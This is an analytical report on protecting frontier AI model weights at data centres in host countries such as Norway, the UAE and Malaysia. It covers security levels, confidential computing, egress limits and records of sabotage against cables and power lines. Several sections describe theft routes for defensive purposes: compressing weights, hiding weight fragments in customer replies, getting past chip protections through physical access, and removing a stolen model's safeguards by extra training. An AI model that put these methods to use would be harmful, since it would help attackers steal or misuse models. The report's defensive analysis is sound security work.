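# Protecting frontier AI model weights in data centres hosted by peripheral countries

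## Model weights, data centres and the countries that host them

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The company that makes the model, its developer, trains it by adjusting the weights on thousands of specialised chips until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the file can then run the model without the developer. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

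Most frontier developers are American, but some of the data centres they rent or plan to rent are in Norway, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and other countries that train no frontier models. The host state is the state where a data centre stands. The home state is the state whose law governs the developer, usually the United States. The operator is the company that runs the building and its machines, and it often comes from a third country. The safety of frontier weights at such a site depends on locks and software, and also on the host state's law, police, intelligence services and power lines. Until recently, these host states had no reason to consider how to protect model weights.

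### What a stolen copy is worth

The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used for each. Two trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at one byte each, or 4 terabytes at two bytes each. Either file fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can carry 2 terabytes out of a building in about four and a half hours. The American research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to stop weight theft, still counted size as an advantage for the defender, because a monitoring system can detect a transfer of terabytes. The model's architecture, the design into which the weights fit, is so much smaller that an engineer can memorise it.

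Data centres also contain expensive chips, some of which are easy to steal. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that Nvidia's H100 is portable enough to smuggle. The owner of a stolen chip will notice that it is missing and can buy another. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and nobody can take the copy back. The thief can also use the model free of the developer's restrictions and monitoring, without having paid to train it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate roughly 750 words with a finished model.

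A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model at scale, so the weights are most useful to a state or large company that already has the chips. The advantage also shrinks as newer models appear. These limits offer little protection in the first months, when the model is at the frontier and its theft does the most damage. By 2024, RAND could already cite at least one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked permanently.

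### Theft, tampering and loss of service

Theft of model weights first hurts the developer, which loses its investment and its lead. The developer's home state loses an advantage over rivals, among which Brookings singles out China. The public bears the risk that someone will use the model for purposes the developer blocks. The host state loses the least, perhaps some reputation and future investment.

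Tampering means changing the weights, or the software that runs them, so that the model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. A saboteur might make it write subtly insecure code for certain customers. This harms those customers, who can be anywhere, including in the host state's own ministries. The developer is held responsible and, if it cannot tell when the change was made, has to distrust everything the site has produced.

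Loss of service, the simplest of the three harms, can result from a fire, a cut cable, or drone attacks like those that damaged Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026. It harms the operator, its customers and the host country's economy. The developer loses computing capacity but keeps its model, as long as another copy exists elsewhere.

The host state has the most direct stake in keeping the site running, while the home state's largest worry is probably theft. A host that writes security rules to limit its own losses will tend to focus on outages, and those rules may make theft easier. For example, keeping a spare copy of the weights at a second site shortens an outage but gives a thief another target. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes that attackers use. An alarm that erases the decryption keys at the first sign of an intruder stops a thief but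 gives a saboteur an easy way to shut down the site. Neither measure protects against a software update that has been tampered with.

### Which hosts are peripheral

A peripheral country is a host country outside the developer's home jurisdiction that companies chose mainly for its power, land or capital, and whose security institutions developed around tasks other than guarding frontier weights. The term does not imply that a country is poor or badly run. Norway is peripheral in this sense, although it is rich, well governed and a member of NATO.

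The main Norwegian site is at Narvik, a port north of the Arctic Circle. In July 2025 OpenAI planned to be the first customer of a 230-megawatt data centre there. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* lists plentiful hydropower, cheap energy and a cool climate among the reasons. OpenAI never concluded the deal, and in April 2026 Microsoft took the capacity instead. Microsoft will get 30,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026), on top of an earlier commitment of $6.2 billion. OpenAI may still use the site, since Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reports that it will lease capacity there through Microsoft.

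The British company Nscale owns the Narvik data centre. It absorbed its joint venture with the Norwegian investor Aker, and in April Nscale (2026) described Narvik as a project under its sole management. Aker (2026) expected to keep 22.7 percent of Nscale. By July Nscale had formed a new venture with the regional power group Nordkraft to run the site, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale, Nordkraft Form Venture to Run Narvik AI Data Center* (2026). Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reported that three buildings totalling 100 megawatts were under contract and due in 2027. In November Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, still described the site as under construction.

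In September 2026 the Norwegian energy directorate, NVE, threatened to fine Nscale for starting to build without a compulsory analysis of the site's waste heat, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026). Waste heat is a normal concern for an energy regulator, so the case doesn't show whether anyone in the Norwegian state has examined the site as a place where model weights might be held.

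The Emirati project is much larger. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the UAE-US AI Campus, a 5-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. G42 is in charge of the project. Its controlling owner, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to the Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The article lists OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners in the first phase, known as Stargate UAE, but does not specify what, if anything, each will rent. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported on 8 December that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. They have yet to be commissioned, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones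 at UAE-US AI campus*, so the site is not yet a working data centre. The later phases will probably be spread around the country rather than built on one campus. The Emirates have many security institutions, but the national security adviser's control of the operator is a problem for an American developer.

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has a cluster of data centre sites. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (AsiaOne, 2026) calls it the epicentre of the country's boom. The Singapore-based developer DayOne now has 30 billion ringgit (about $7.3 billion) in financing for capacity there (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*), but its tenants are not publicly known. OpenAI has signed for dedicated capacity at two Malaysian sites of the Australian company Firmus, though not necessarily in Johor (Wang, 2026,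 *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity*). A third operator, Aolani, has only letters of intent, for 500 megawatts across several Malaysian sites from late 2027, and its intended customers are global cloud and AI companies (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity*). Malaysia fits the definition, but an American developer's weights could sit in a Malaysian building run by an Australian or Singaporean operator, which would bring a third country's law into any dispute.

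The United Kingdom is also outside the American legal order, but it fits the rest of the definition badly. It is short of power. Nscale planned 50 megawatts and 23,040 Nvidia chips at Loughton in Essex, but Microsoft cancelled its tenancy in October 2026 after grid officials said that adequate power would not come until the 2030s (Wheatley, 2026, *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*). Nscale says it remains committed to the site and is looking for other sources of power. OpenAI has dropped its own British Stargate project, and Google is taking an Nscale data centre in London, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. Britain also has GCHQ, one of the larger signals intelligence agencies, and the headquarters of Google DeepMind, so its services have had a frontier developer in the country for years. Even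 so, Britain and Norway differ only in degree on this point, because no state, including the United States, built its security institutions with model weights in mind.

It is not publicly known whether any of these sites holds, or will hold, frontier weights. The term "AI workloads" in the announcements could mean a frontier model or a small one. Chips can only run a model whose weights are in their memory, so a site that runs a frontier model for users must hold that model's weights, normally in many working copies. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. If the campus itself runs those models, their weights will be in Abu Dhabi.

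### Why the sites go abroad

Companies usually build AI data centres abroad because they need power. A large AI data centre can draw a gigawatt or more, and in some parts of the United States a grid connection takes years, according to Brookings. Permits and environmental reviews add delay, and some counties have stopped new construction. Other governments offer spare energy, quicker permits and subsidies. Gulf states also offer money. The UAE got access to American chips in return for cutting its AI ties with China and investing in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

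The shortage is easy to overstate. Brookings itself ranks the United States among the fastest countries in the world at getting power to a new site, and American developers increasingly build their own power plants beside their data centres. The hosts' advantage also may not last. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to account for about 40 percent of Johor's electricity demand by 2035 (Hsiao, 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*). Johor has already had Malaysia's first protests against a data centre. Nordic governments are also moving towards stricter rules because their grids are strained (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Nordic datacentre investments surge amid tightening licence rules*).

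A data centre's workload matters as much as its location. Inference, or answering users' queries, works better close to the users. A training run can happen almost anywhere, so a developer could keep it at home for safety or send it wherever power is cheap. Brookings therefore asks which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions, and on what conditions, rather than whether frontier infrastructure should ever go abroad. It expects the answer to vary with the operator's nationality, the workload and how closely the host's interests match those of the United States. It also names two dangers that physical security does not address. Local law may compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates, and a host that holds much of the American computing base gains leverage in any dispute.

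The August 2026 paper raises this question but does not answer it. Brookings plans further papers over nine months, with funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which has its own interest in where data centres may be built. Meanwhile, companies are building data centres that will be nearly impossible to move once finished.

### RAND's five security levels

How well a site must protect weights depends on who might attack it. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and gave each a matching security level (SL1 to SL5). Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

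| Level | What the system can probably stop | Who that includes | Some measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks of moderate effort (OC2) | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs | Guarded data centres, central management of encryption keys |
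| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Sweeps for hidden devices, approval by several people for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run such operations over 100 times a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing (chips that keep data encrypted outside a protected area) |
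| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Dedicated teams that tailor their research to one target | Requirements in the separate SL5 Standard |

SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. Meeting SL2 is therefore weak evidence that a site with local technicians, contractors and cleaners is secure. The evidence is thinner at the top of the scale. The 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed far less about what attackers can do at OC4 and OC5 than about what weak attackers can do, and the most advanced operations seldom become public.

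The scale measures protection against theft only. RAND deliberately excluded tampering and outages, so a site could meet SL4 and still lose power when one transformer fails. RAND also mostly assumed that the attacker would be a foreign intelligence service working in secret. It warned that organisations will find it significantly harder to secure weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operations on their own soil. A developer that reaches SL4 at home therefore cannot assume that the same equipment will achieve SL4 in Abu Dhabi.

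### Who has to do their part

RAND wrote its measures for AI companies. At a site abroad, much of the protection is in other hands, and Narvik shows how many.

- The developer, possibly OpenAI, decides which weights to send and who gets the keys.
- Microsoft, as tenant, runs the software and decides which of its staff can reach the machines.
- Nscale and Nordkraft employ the people with physical access: guards, technicians, whoever fixes the cooling.
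- Nvidia and the other suppliers can introduce a weakness before delivery. RAND's SL3 extends to the whole supply chain, down to the air conditioners.
- The building contractor, Hent, has workers on the site before most of the security exists. A device that one of them hides in a wall in 2026 will still be there in 2027.
- Statnett, the national grid company, can lose the site its power without anybody touching the fence. The firms that own the fibre cables can do the same to its connections.
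- The police and the fire service answer the alarm. RAND's 38 routes to the weights include an armed break-in and a military takeover, and private guards can do little about either except delay the attackers until the police or the army arrives.
- Norway's security and intelligence services know which foreign agents are active in the region, if anyone does. They help only if somebody has told them what is in the building.
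- The home state may know who is planning an attack. It can also attach conditions to the export of the chips, but it has no police in Narvik.

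## Deciding which weights may be at the site, and in what form

Before any weights reach the site, the developer decides which to send and in what form. Its options can be ranked by how much they put within reach of an attacker inside the building. The security levels in the last column are judgements based on who would want to steal what is there.

| What is at the site | What an attacker on site could take | Security level |
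|---|---|---|
| No frontier weights | Chips, customers' data, models that are old or public anyway | SL2 |
| Encrypted copies in storage only | A file that is useless without its key | SL3 for the site; for the key, whatever the weights themselves need |
| Weights in use for customers | A complete working copy of a released model, and what customers send to it | SL4 |
| Weights in use for research or training | Unreleased models, half-trained versions, training code and methods | SL5 |

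A site with no frontier weights can still run older models or open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights). Nobody gains much by stealing either kind, but tampering remains a danger because customers rely on these models' answers too.

An encrypted copy in storage exposes little as long as the key is elsewhere. But a thief could keep the file and steal the key years later, so the developer has to guard the key for as long as the model matters. Storage alone is of little use to the data centre's owner, because in practice no chip can run a frontier model that stays encrypted. The main reason to allow storage is to have a spare copy.

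The chips need the weights in readable form to answer customers' requests, so an attacker could steal a complete working model. Intelligence agencies would want such a model, so the site needs SL4 security. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's safety policy includes the same level in its security recommendations to the industry.

The attacker may also be the company that hosts the weights. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams at its hosts, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and probably cannot. The claim is disputed, but outsiders have more reason to doubt that weights would be safe from G42, whose controlling owner is the Emirati national security adviser, than from these three American companies, which have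 a great deal to lose.

Research weights can be stronger than any model available to customers. In August 2026, Anthropic said its staff heavily use a "Model 2", which it has no plans to release, for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A thief at a research site could also take the methods that produced such a model. A saboteur there could do lasting damage, because a change made during training goes into every later copy, and the developer has no clean original to compare them with.

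The same chips can run a model for customers one day and train one the next, with no visible change to the building. A permit should therefore name the models and what the site may do with them, because permission for "AI workloads" would cover every use, including training.

### Running a model on someone else's machines

The developer can set up several protections without help from the host state. Most of them belong to confidential computing, which limits the places where readable weights exist. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, explain the attraction: a developer can run its weights on hardware it does not own and still control them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published plans or proposals that involve it. In outline, a full version would work like this:

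1. The developer encrypts the weights at home and sends only the encrypted file. The usual methods also reveal any change to the file, so this step guards against tampering as well as theft.
2. The key stays on a server in the home state. Nobody in Narvik can give it to a thief or a court, because nobody in Narvik has it.
3. A chip at the site starts up, records which firmware and software it is running, and signs the record with a secret that the manufacturer built into it. This signed record is the attestation.
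4. The server at home checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved software. If both are in order, it sends the key in a form that only that chip can open.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. The operator's administrators, who control the rest of the machine, see only encrypted data.
6. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so many chips share it and exchange data all the time. They encrypt these links too, because otherwise a device on a cable could read the traffic.
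7. Sensors detect attempts to open or probe the hardware. The chip then erases its keys, leaving an encrypted file that nobody at the site can read.

Keeping the key in the home state also lets the developer shut the model down remotely. If keys expire after a day, the developer can stop renewing them when something looks wrong. However, the site then depends on its connection to the home state. If somebody cuts Narvik's cables, chips that already have a key can keep working until it expires, but a chip that restarts cannot get a new one. If the power also failed that day, the model would stay offline even after the power returned. A key server inside the building would avoid this, but a thief or the host government could then reach it.

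Attestation shows that a chip is running approved software, but not that the software is sound. If someone corrupts an update before the developer signs it, the update will still pass every check. Attestation also depends on the chip makers, which by default manage the secrets behind it in current systems. Their products have no common attestation format, so a developer has to build separate checks for each make of processor.

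*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that a non-profit task force wrote with security staff from frontier developers, describes another gap. Current chips cannot stop an attacker from combining individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. As possible remedies, the draft mentions having firmware check that operations run only in an approved order, or having the developer bundle operations into larger blocks and verify each block in advance. Both add work, and the draft leaves open whether either is practical for training and research.

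### What physical access changes

Confidential computing works best against attackers who come in over the network or control the server's software, and is much weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025 university researchers showed that such a person could defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD processors, and in one case could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. The chip makers replied that they do not design these products to withstand physical attack. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still listed the exclusion of physical attacks among the gaps between commercial chips and SL5.

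The reply is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who mostly worries about hackers and about other customers on the same machine. It should do little to reassure a developer whose weights are in a foreign data centre, because the operator's technicians have to handle the machines to repair them, and the host country's intelligence service may be able to get in on a pretext.

The hardware has other weak points. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory protection and code checks depend on a protected area of the server's main processor, so a failure there can also expose the AI chip. Gekker and colleagues count dozens of components in even the most advanced systems, any of which could expose the weights if compromised. They conclude that current products were not built to withstand sustained attack by the most capable states.

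The proposed replacement is a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing inside one tamper-resistant case. It would accept only a few kinds of request, mainly requests to run the model. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance able to withstand the most capable states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Even with the module in place, a rival could train an imitation on the model's answers.

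Until something like it exists, confidential computing abroad is worth having as protection against remote hackers and dishonest administrators. The site has to rely on doors, cameras and a rule that nobody works alone to stop someone from spending hours alone with a server. Guards therefore remain just as important when a developer aiming for SL4, which includes confidential computing, buys the right chips.

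### How much an egress limit helps

An egress limit does not depend on anyone noticing the attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an adversary cannot steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. The limit has to be in hardware, so that an attacker who controls the software cannot raise it.

A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection's speed in bits per second gives the shortest time in which someone could steal the whole model over the network.

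| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

At the first speed, the thief has the whole model before anyone reads the alarm. If the transfer takes 44 hours, a well-staffed security team has a fair chance of stopping it, though perhaps not over a holiday weekend. If it takes 185 days, the thief has to keep it hidden the whole time.

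In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary" egress controls in place, among more than 100 security measures aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states. It did not publish its limit on how fast data could leave its systems. It expected to reach rates low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into those systems.

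#### What the limit costs

Answers to customers have to leave through the same connection. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an uncompressed token takes up about 17 bits. A limit of 1 megabit per second lets out roughly 59,000 tokens a second, which is a lot for one office but very little for a large data centre. If each of the 30,000 chips planned for Narvik produced 1,000 tokens a second (the real figure depends on the model and is not public), the site would need 510 megabits per second for text alone. At that speed, 2 terabytes can leave in under nine hours. Images, speech and video would need far more capacity.

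Compression helps because text shrinks more easily than weights do. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compressed model-written text to about 9 percent of its size without loss, using small models adapted to each topic. On the assumptions above, Narvik could manage with about 46 megabits per second, and stealing the weights would take four days. However, the sender and receiver need identical models, and small differences between machines can garble the result.

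The same researchers also tested a more drastic scheme in which the strong model sends only yes-or-no replies instead of text. A weaker model drafts an answer, asks the strong model ten questions about it and then revises it. With those ten bits of information, the weaker model closed between 23 and 72 percent of the gap between the two models on standard benchmarks, and between 7 and 38 percent on harder ones.

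Much of that gain came from the weak model itself. On one set of algebra problems that only the stronger models had solved, the weak model corrected about 29 percent of its errors when it answered its own questions, and about 28 percent when the strong model answered them. The tests also covered only mathematics, science and code, where an answer is right or wrong. Still, the idea suits a hesitant host or developer, because the strong model could stay in the United States while the weak one ran in Narvik, which would then hold no frontier weights.

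The limit hampers training across several sites most. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model, and for a very large model an update can be about as large as the weights. If each update were 2 terabytes, a single exchange at 100 megabits per second would take 44 hours. The SL5 draft has people carry anything above the limit by hand on encrypted drives, and says that distributed training may prove infeasible as a result. Its only suggestion, which it calls speculative, is a form of training in which couriers deliver updates once a day. If the later phases of the Emirati project are spread around the country, each location could serve customers separately, but the locations would struggle to train one model together. A courier would also have to carry any model trained in Abu Dhabi back to the developer's home country.

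#### How a thief could get around it

A thief can also compress the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that shrinking weights by a factor of 16 to 100 could cut a theft from months to days, although they tested this on small models. The 2-terabyte file already stores each weight in one byte instead of the more common two, so compression at the low end of that range would make it about eight times smaller and cut the 185 days to 23.

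An attacker who controls the servers can also steal the weights slowly, hiding pieces of them in ordinary replies to customers, spread over so many machines and accounts that no single stream of traffic stands out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check in which separate, trusted machines repeat a sample of the model's work and flag replies that the genuine model would have been unlikely to give. The paper estimates that, for a model of 1 terabyte, the check would lengthen a hidden theft from about a day to more than 200 days.

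The check cannot close the leak completely, because a site that serves customers has to send them something. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), a newer version of the check failed to detect some attacks within 250 responses when they hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At the output assumed for Narvik, 0.03 bits per token comes to 0.9 megabits per second, enough to leak 2 terabytes in about 206 days if nobody noticed.

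Small secrets are even harder to contain. A typical encryption key is 256 bits long and can be sent out in under a millisecond at 1 megabit per second. A thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the key. The encrypted file should therefore also be kept behind the bandwidth limit, and any copy stored elsewhere should have a different key.

An egress limit on the network also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so its protection is limited by how well the site searches people as they leave.

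### The SL5 Standard on foreign soil

Thiergart and colleagues set out what a site would need to withstand the most capable states, a level of security called SL5. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Version 0.1 of their requirements mainly covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that developers can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

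Its central idea is the weight enclave, an isolated network that contains the weights and as little else as possible. Only software that the developer has tested and signed may run there, and researchers may not try out code inside it. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, behind its own egress limit. A larger research network surrounds the enclaves. It can extend to other sites over encrypted links but has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Each link between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw.

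The standard covers development, training and the developer's own use of its models, and rules out any part that outsiders can reach. A data centre that serves customers over the internet therefore cannot comply with version 0.1, however well guarded it is. Much of the business planned for these sites is presumably of this kind, and for that work SL4 is the highest level it makes sense to require.

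The buildings have to follow parts of ICD 705, the American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, generally without windows. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, from which a nearby spy could recover information. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must cut those signals to one ten-billionth of their power. Guards have five minutes to respond to an alarm if sensitive material is in the open and 15 if it is in approved containers. The five-minute limit probably applies here, because thousands of running chips would not fit in such containers.

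A developer with enough money could order most of the construction as easily in Norway as in Texas, if it started early. Narvik's three buildings are due in 2027, and the first two in Abu Dhabi are complete. The standard treats enclosures and shielding of this kind as features that nobody can add at short notice, so unless the buildings' designers planned for them, the owners would have to rebuild rather than upgrade.

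No chip on sale, at home or abroad, meets the standard. To meet it, a chip would have to block access from the rest of the server without relying on the server's main processor, and resist physical attack wherever data is readable. Manufacturers have to include these features before they finalise a design.

A company also needs the American government's cooperation to get some equipment. Only the government and its contractors can use the encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies for classified information, or a programme that supplies chips from trusted factories. Washington might let a contractor use this equipment in a building run by G42, but that would be surprising.

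Certification is easier, perhaps too easy, because version 0.1 lets the company's own security chief or the site's manager approve the building. The draft leaves open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The question is more pressing abroad. If the site manager worked for G42, an American developer would be relying on the approval of the company it most needed to check. The draft also sorts staff into five tiers of trust but does not settle how to screen people who are not US citizens.

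Any cable that carries enclave traffic out of the secure area needs a hardened, alarmed duct. Outside the fence, the duct also requires permission to dig and someone to respond when the alarm goes off, so the cabling depends partly on the host.

Developers are finding the isolation difficult even in their home countries. Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap in May 2026 that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had prototyped its main research work under such conditions, mostly to measure the lost productivity, but without matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon and added physical security at data centres to its goals for July 2027.

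The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5, and that on the present path AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5. A developer that keeps its research weights in the United States will therefore not have SL5 protection either. But it will avoid putting the machines within reach of a foreign operator and a foreign intelligence service, which is reason enough to keep research and training out of peripheral countries for the next few years.

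### Whether ageing makes theft harmless

Model weights lose value as newer models appear, usually within months, and open-weight models reach similar capability soon after. A rival willing to wait can download a comparable model for free instead of stealing one. If so, a developer could accept a moderate risk of theft in return for cheap Norwegian power.

Slow theft is tolerable only because weights lose value over time. If they kept their value, an egress limit of 1 megabit per second would only delay the loss. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues likewise note that a model leaked over months or years may no longer be valuable by the time the leak is complete.

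A stolen model loses value as it ages, but a quick thief gets it while it is still at the frontier, and an intruder who stays hidden can keep taking new models for as long as they arrive at the site. Ageing also does nothing to prevent tampering, which harms the people who are using the model now.

A lead of a few months may also soon become more valuable. Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields that include weapons development and AI itself. A state with enough chips could then use a stolen model to develop its successor, and might keep or widen the lead it gained from the theft. Nobody knows whether research will speed up that much. If it does, the most important weights will be those used for research, which also have no free substitute.

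The arguments about misuse are more evenly balanced. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, and a thief could remove them. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of extra training did this without reducing the model's abilities. A stolen model remains just as capable of helping with an attack as it ages, but it adds little once an open-weight model can give the same help. The harm from the theft is then that dangerous help became available some months early, which could matter if governments and companies need those months to fix the weaknesses that the new model can exploit.

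The argument from ageing therefore supports sending models abroad late. A developer could serve a new model from home until open-weight models had matched its most dangerous abilities, then move it to Narvik or Abu Dhabi. Customers near the site would wait slightly longer for answers from the newest model, and the host would have to accept that its expensive new chips were running older models.

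## Estimating the risk of sabotage from the record on power and cables

Someone could stop a data centre without entering it by attacking the power lines and fibre cables it depends on. At a site like Narvik, these run for many kilometres beyond the fence, mostly unguarded. Since 2022, ships, arsonists and hackers have damaged or interfered with such infrastructure in northern Europe often enough to give a rough idea of the risk. Some of these incidents may have been deniable sabotage, meaning deliberate damage that could plausibly be explained as an accident or private crime.

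The table lists the best-documented cases. It omits attacks by armed forces, such as the drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres, which call for different defences.

| Case | Damage | Repair time | Attribution and legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svalbard cable, January 2022 | One of two fibre cables to mainland Norway; the other carried the traffic | Several months | Police suspected human activity, possibly a Russian trawler, but dropped the case for lack of evidence |
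| Nord Stream, September 2022 | Explosions broke three of four gas pipelines | Still out of use years later | German prosecutors suspect a group of Ukrainians; Italy extradited one in November 2025 |
| Balticconnector, October 2023 | A gas pipeline and telecoms cables | About six months for the pipeline | Anchor of the Chinese ship Newnew Polar Bear; China blamed a storm; Hong Kong charged the captain in 2025 |
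| Two Baltic telecoms cables, November 2024 | Links from Finland to Germany and Lithuania to Sweden | About ten days | Suspicion fell on the Chinese ship Yi Peng 3; Swedish accident investigators could not establish intent |
| Estlink 2, December 2024 | A power cable and four telecoms cables | About six months for the power cable | Anchor of the tanker Eagle S; an appeal court revived the prosecution in August 2026 |
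| Bremanger dam, April 2025 | Hackers opened a valve for about four hours; no lasting damage | Hours | Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers; no known trial |
| Berlin pylons, September 2025 | Arson cut power to about 50,000 customers | About 60 hours | An anonymous far-left letter claimed the attack; no known conviction |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Hackers disabled controllers at more than 30 wind and solar farms; no blackout | No customers lost power | Investigators blamed Russian state hackers but disagreed over which group; no known trial |
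| Fitburg, December 2025 | Two telecoms cables | Probably days or weeks | A Finnish court jailed the captain and a crew member in November 2026; the captain will appeal |
| Berlin cable bridge, January 2026 | Arson cut power to about 45,000 homes and 2,200 businesses | More than four days | The far-left "Vulkangruppe" claimed it; federal prosecutors took over; no known conviction |
| Liepāja cable, January 2026 | One telecoms cable off Latvia; users there noticed nothing | Unclear | Police boarded a ship but found no evidence against it |

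The hackers did the least harm. At Bremanger in Norway, they released about 500 litres of water a second into a river that could easily take it. In Poland they also attacked a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people, but it kept running. In both countries they exploited weak passwords or remote logins that did not require a second proof of identity, a precaution that RAND expects even at SL1.

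Arsonists with no special skills did much more. The letter about Berlin's September 2025 fire named companies in a nearby technology park as the target, and the one about the January 2026 fire complained about AI data centres' energy use. In March 2024 the Vulkangruppe also claimed a fire at a pylon near Tesla's factory outside Berlin, which stopped production for about a week. A group with these motives could easily target an AI data centre next.

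The table cannot give a yearly rate of attack, because it contains only the cases that made the news. For every cable in it, many others broke elsewhere without anyone suspecting a government.

### Sabotage or accident

The cable industry's international committee counts about 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide, mostly from anchors and fishing gear. A ship that drags its anchor through the shallow, crowded Baltic will often hit something on the seabed. Sweden concluded in early 2025 that a ship had broken another Baltic cable by accident.

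Western governments have also grown more doubtful about sabotage. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that American and European intelligence services were leaning towards the view that the Baltic cases were accidents. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reported that several governments around the North and Baltic seas were increasingly confident that the breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them.

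In the Eagle S case, some of the best evidence for an accident came from the prosecutors. Their charges, set out in *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025), described a worn brake on the anchor winch, a loose latch held down with a turnbuckle, a corroded pin that snapped under load, and a rusty backup steel cable fastened to the wrong part of the winch. The prosecutors argued that officers who sailed with such equipment must have known that the anchor was likely to fall, but did not allege that the officers wanted to cut undersea cables or were following anyone's orders.

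Many ships in similar condition sail the same route. Martin estimates that Russia's "shadow fleet", which carries oil and other sanctioned goods, has up to 1,000 ageing vessels with obscure owners. A fleet like that would break cables from time to time even without orders from the Russian government.

The Fitburg case is harder to explain as an accident. On 31 December 2025, the cargo ship dragged its anchor chain and the shank of its anchor along the seabed for about 130 kilometres. The court found that the locking mechanism worked and that the anchor had been up when the ship left St Petersburg the day before (Demokraatti, *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta*, 2026). It also found that the anchor went down in Russian waters (Perälä, *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, 2026). The court concluded that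 the captain and a crew member had acted intentionally, which both deny.

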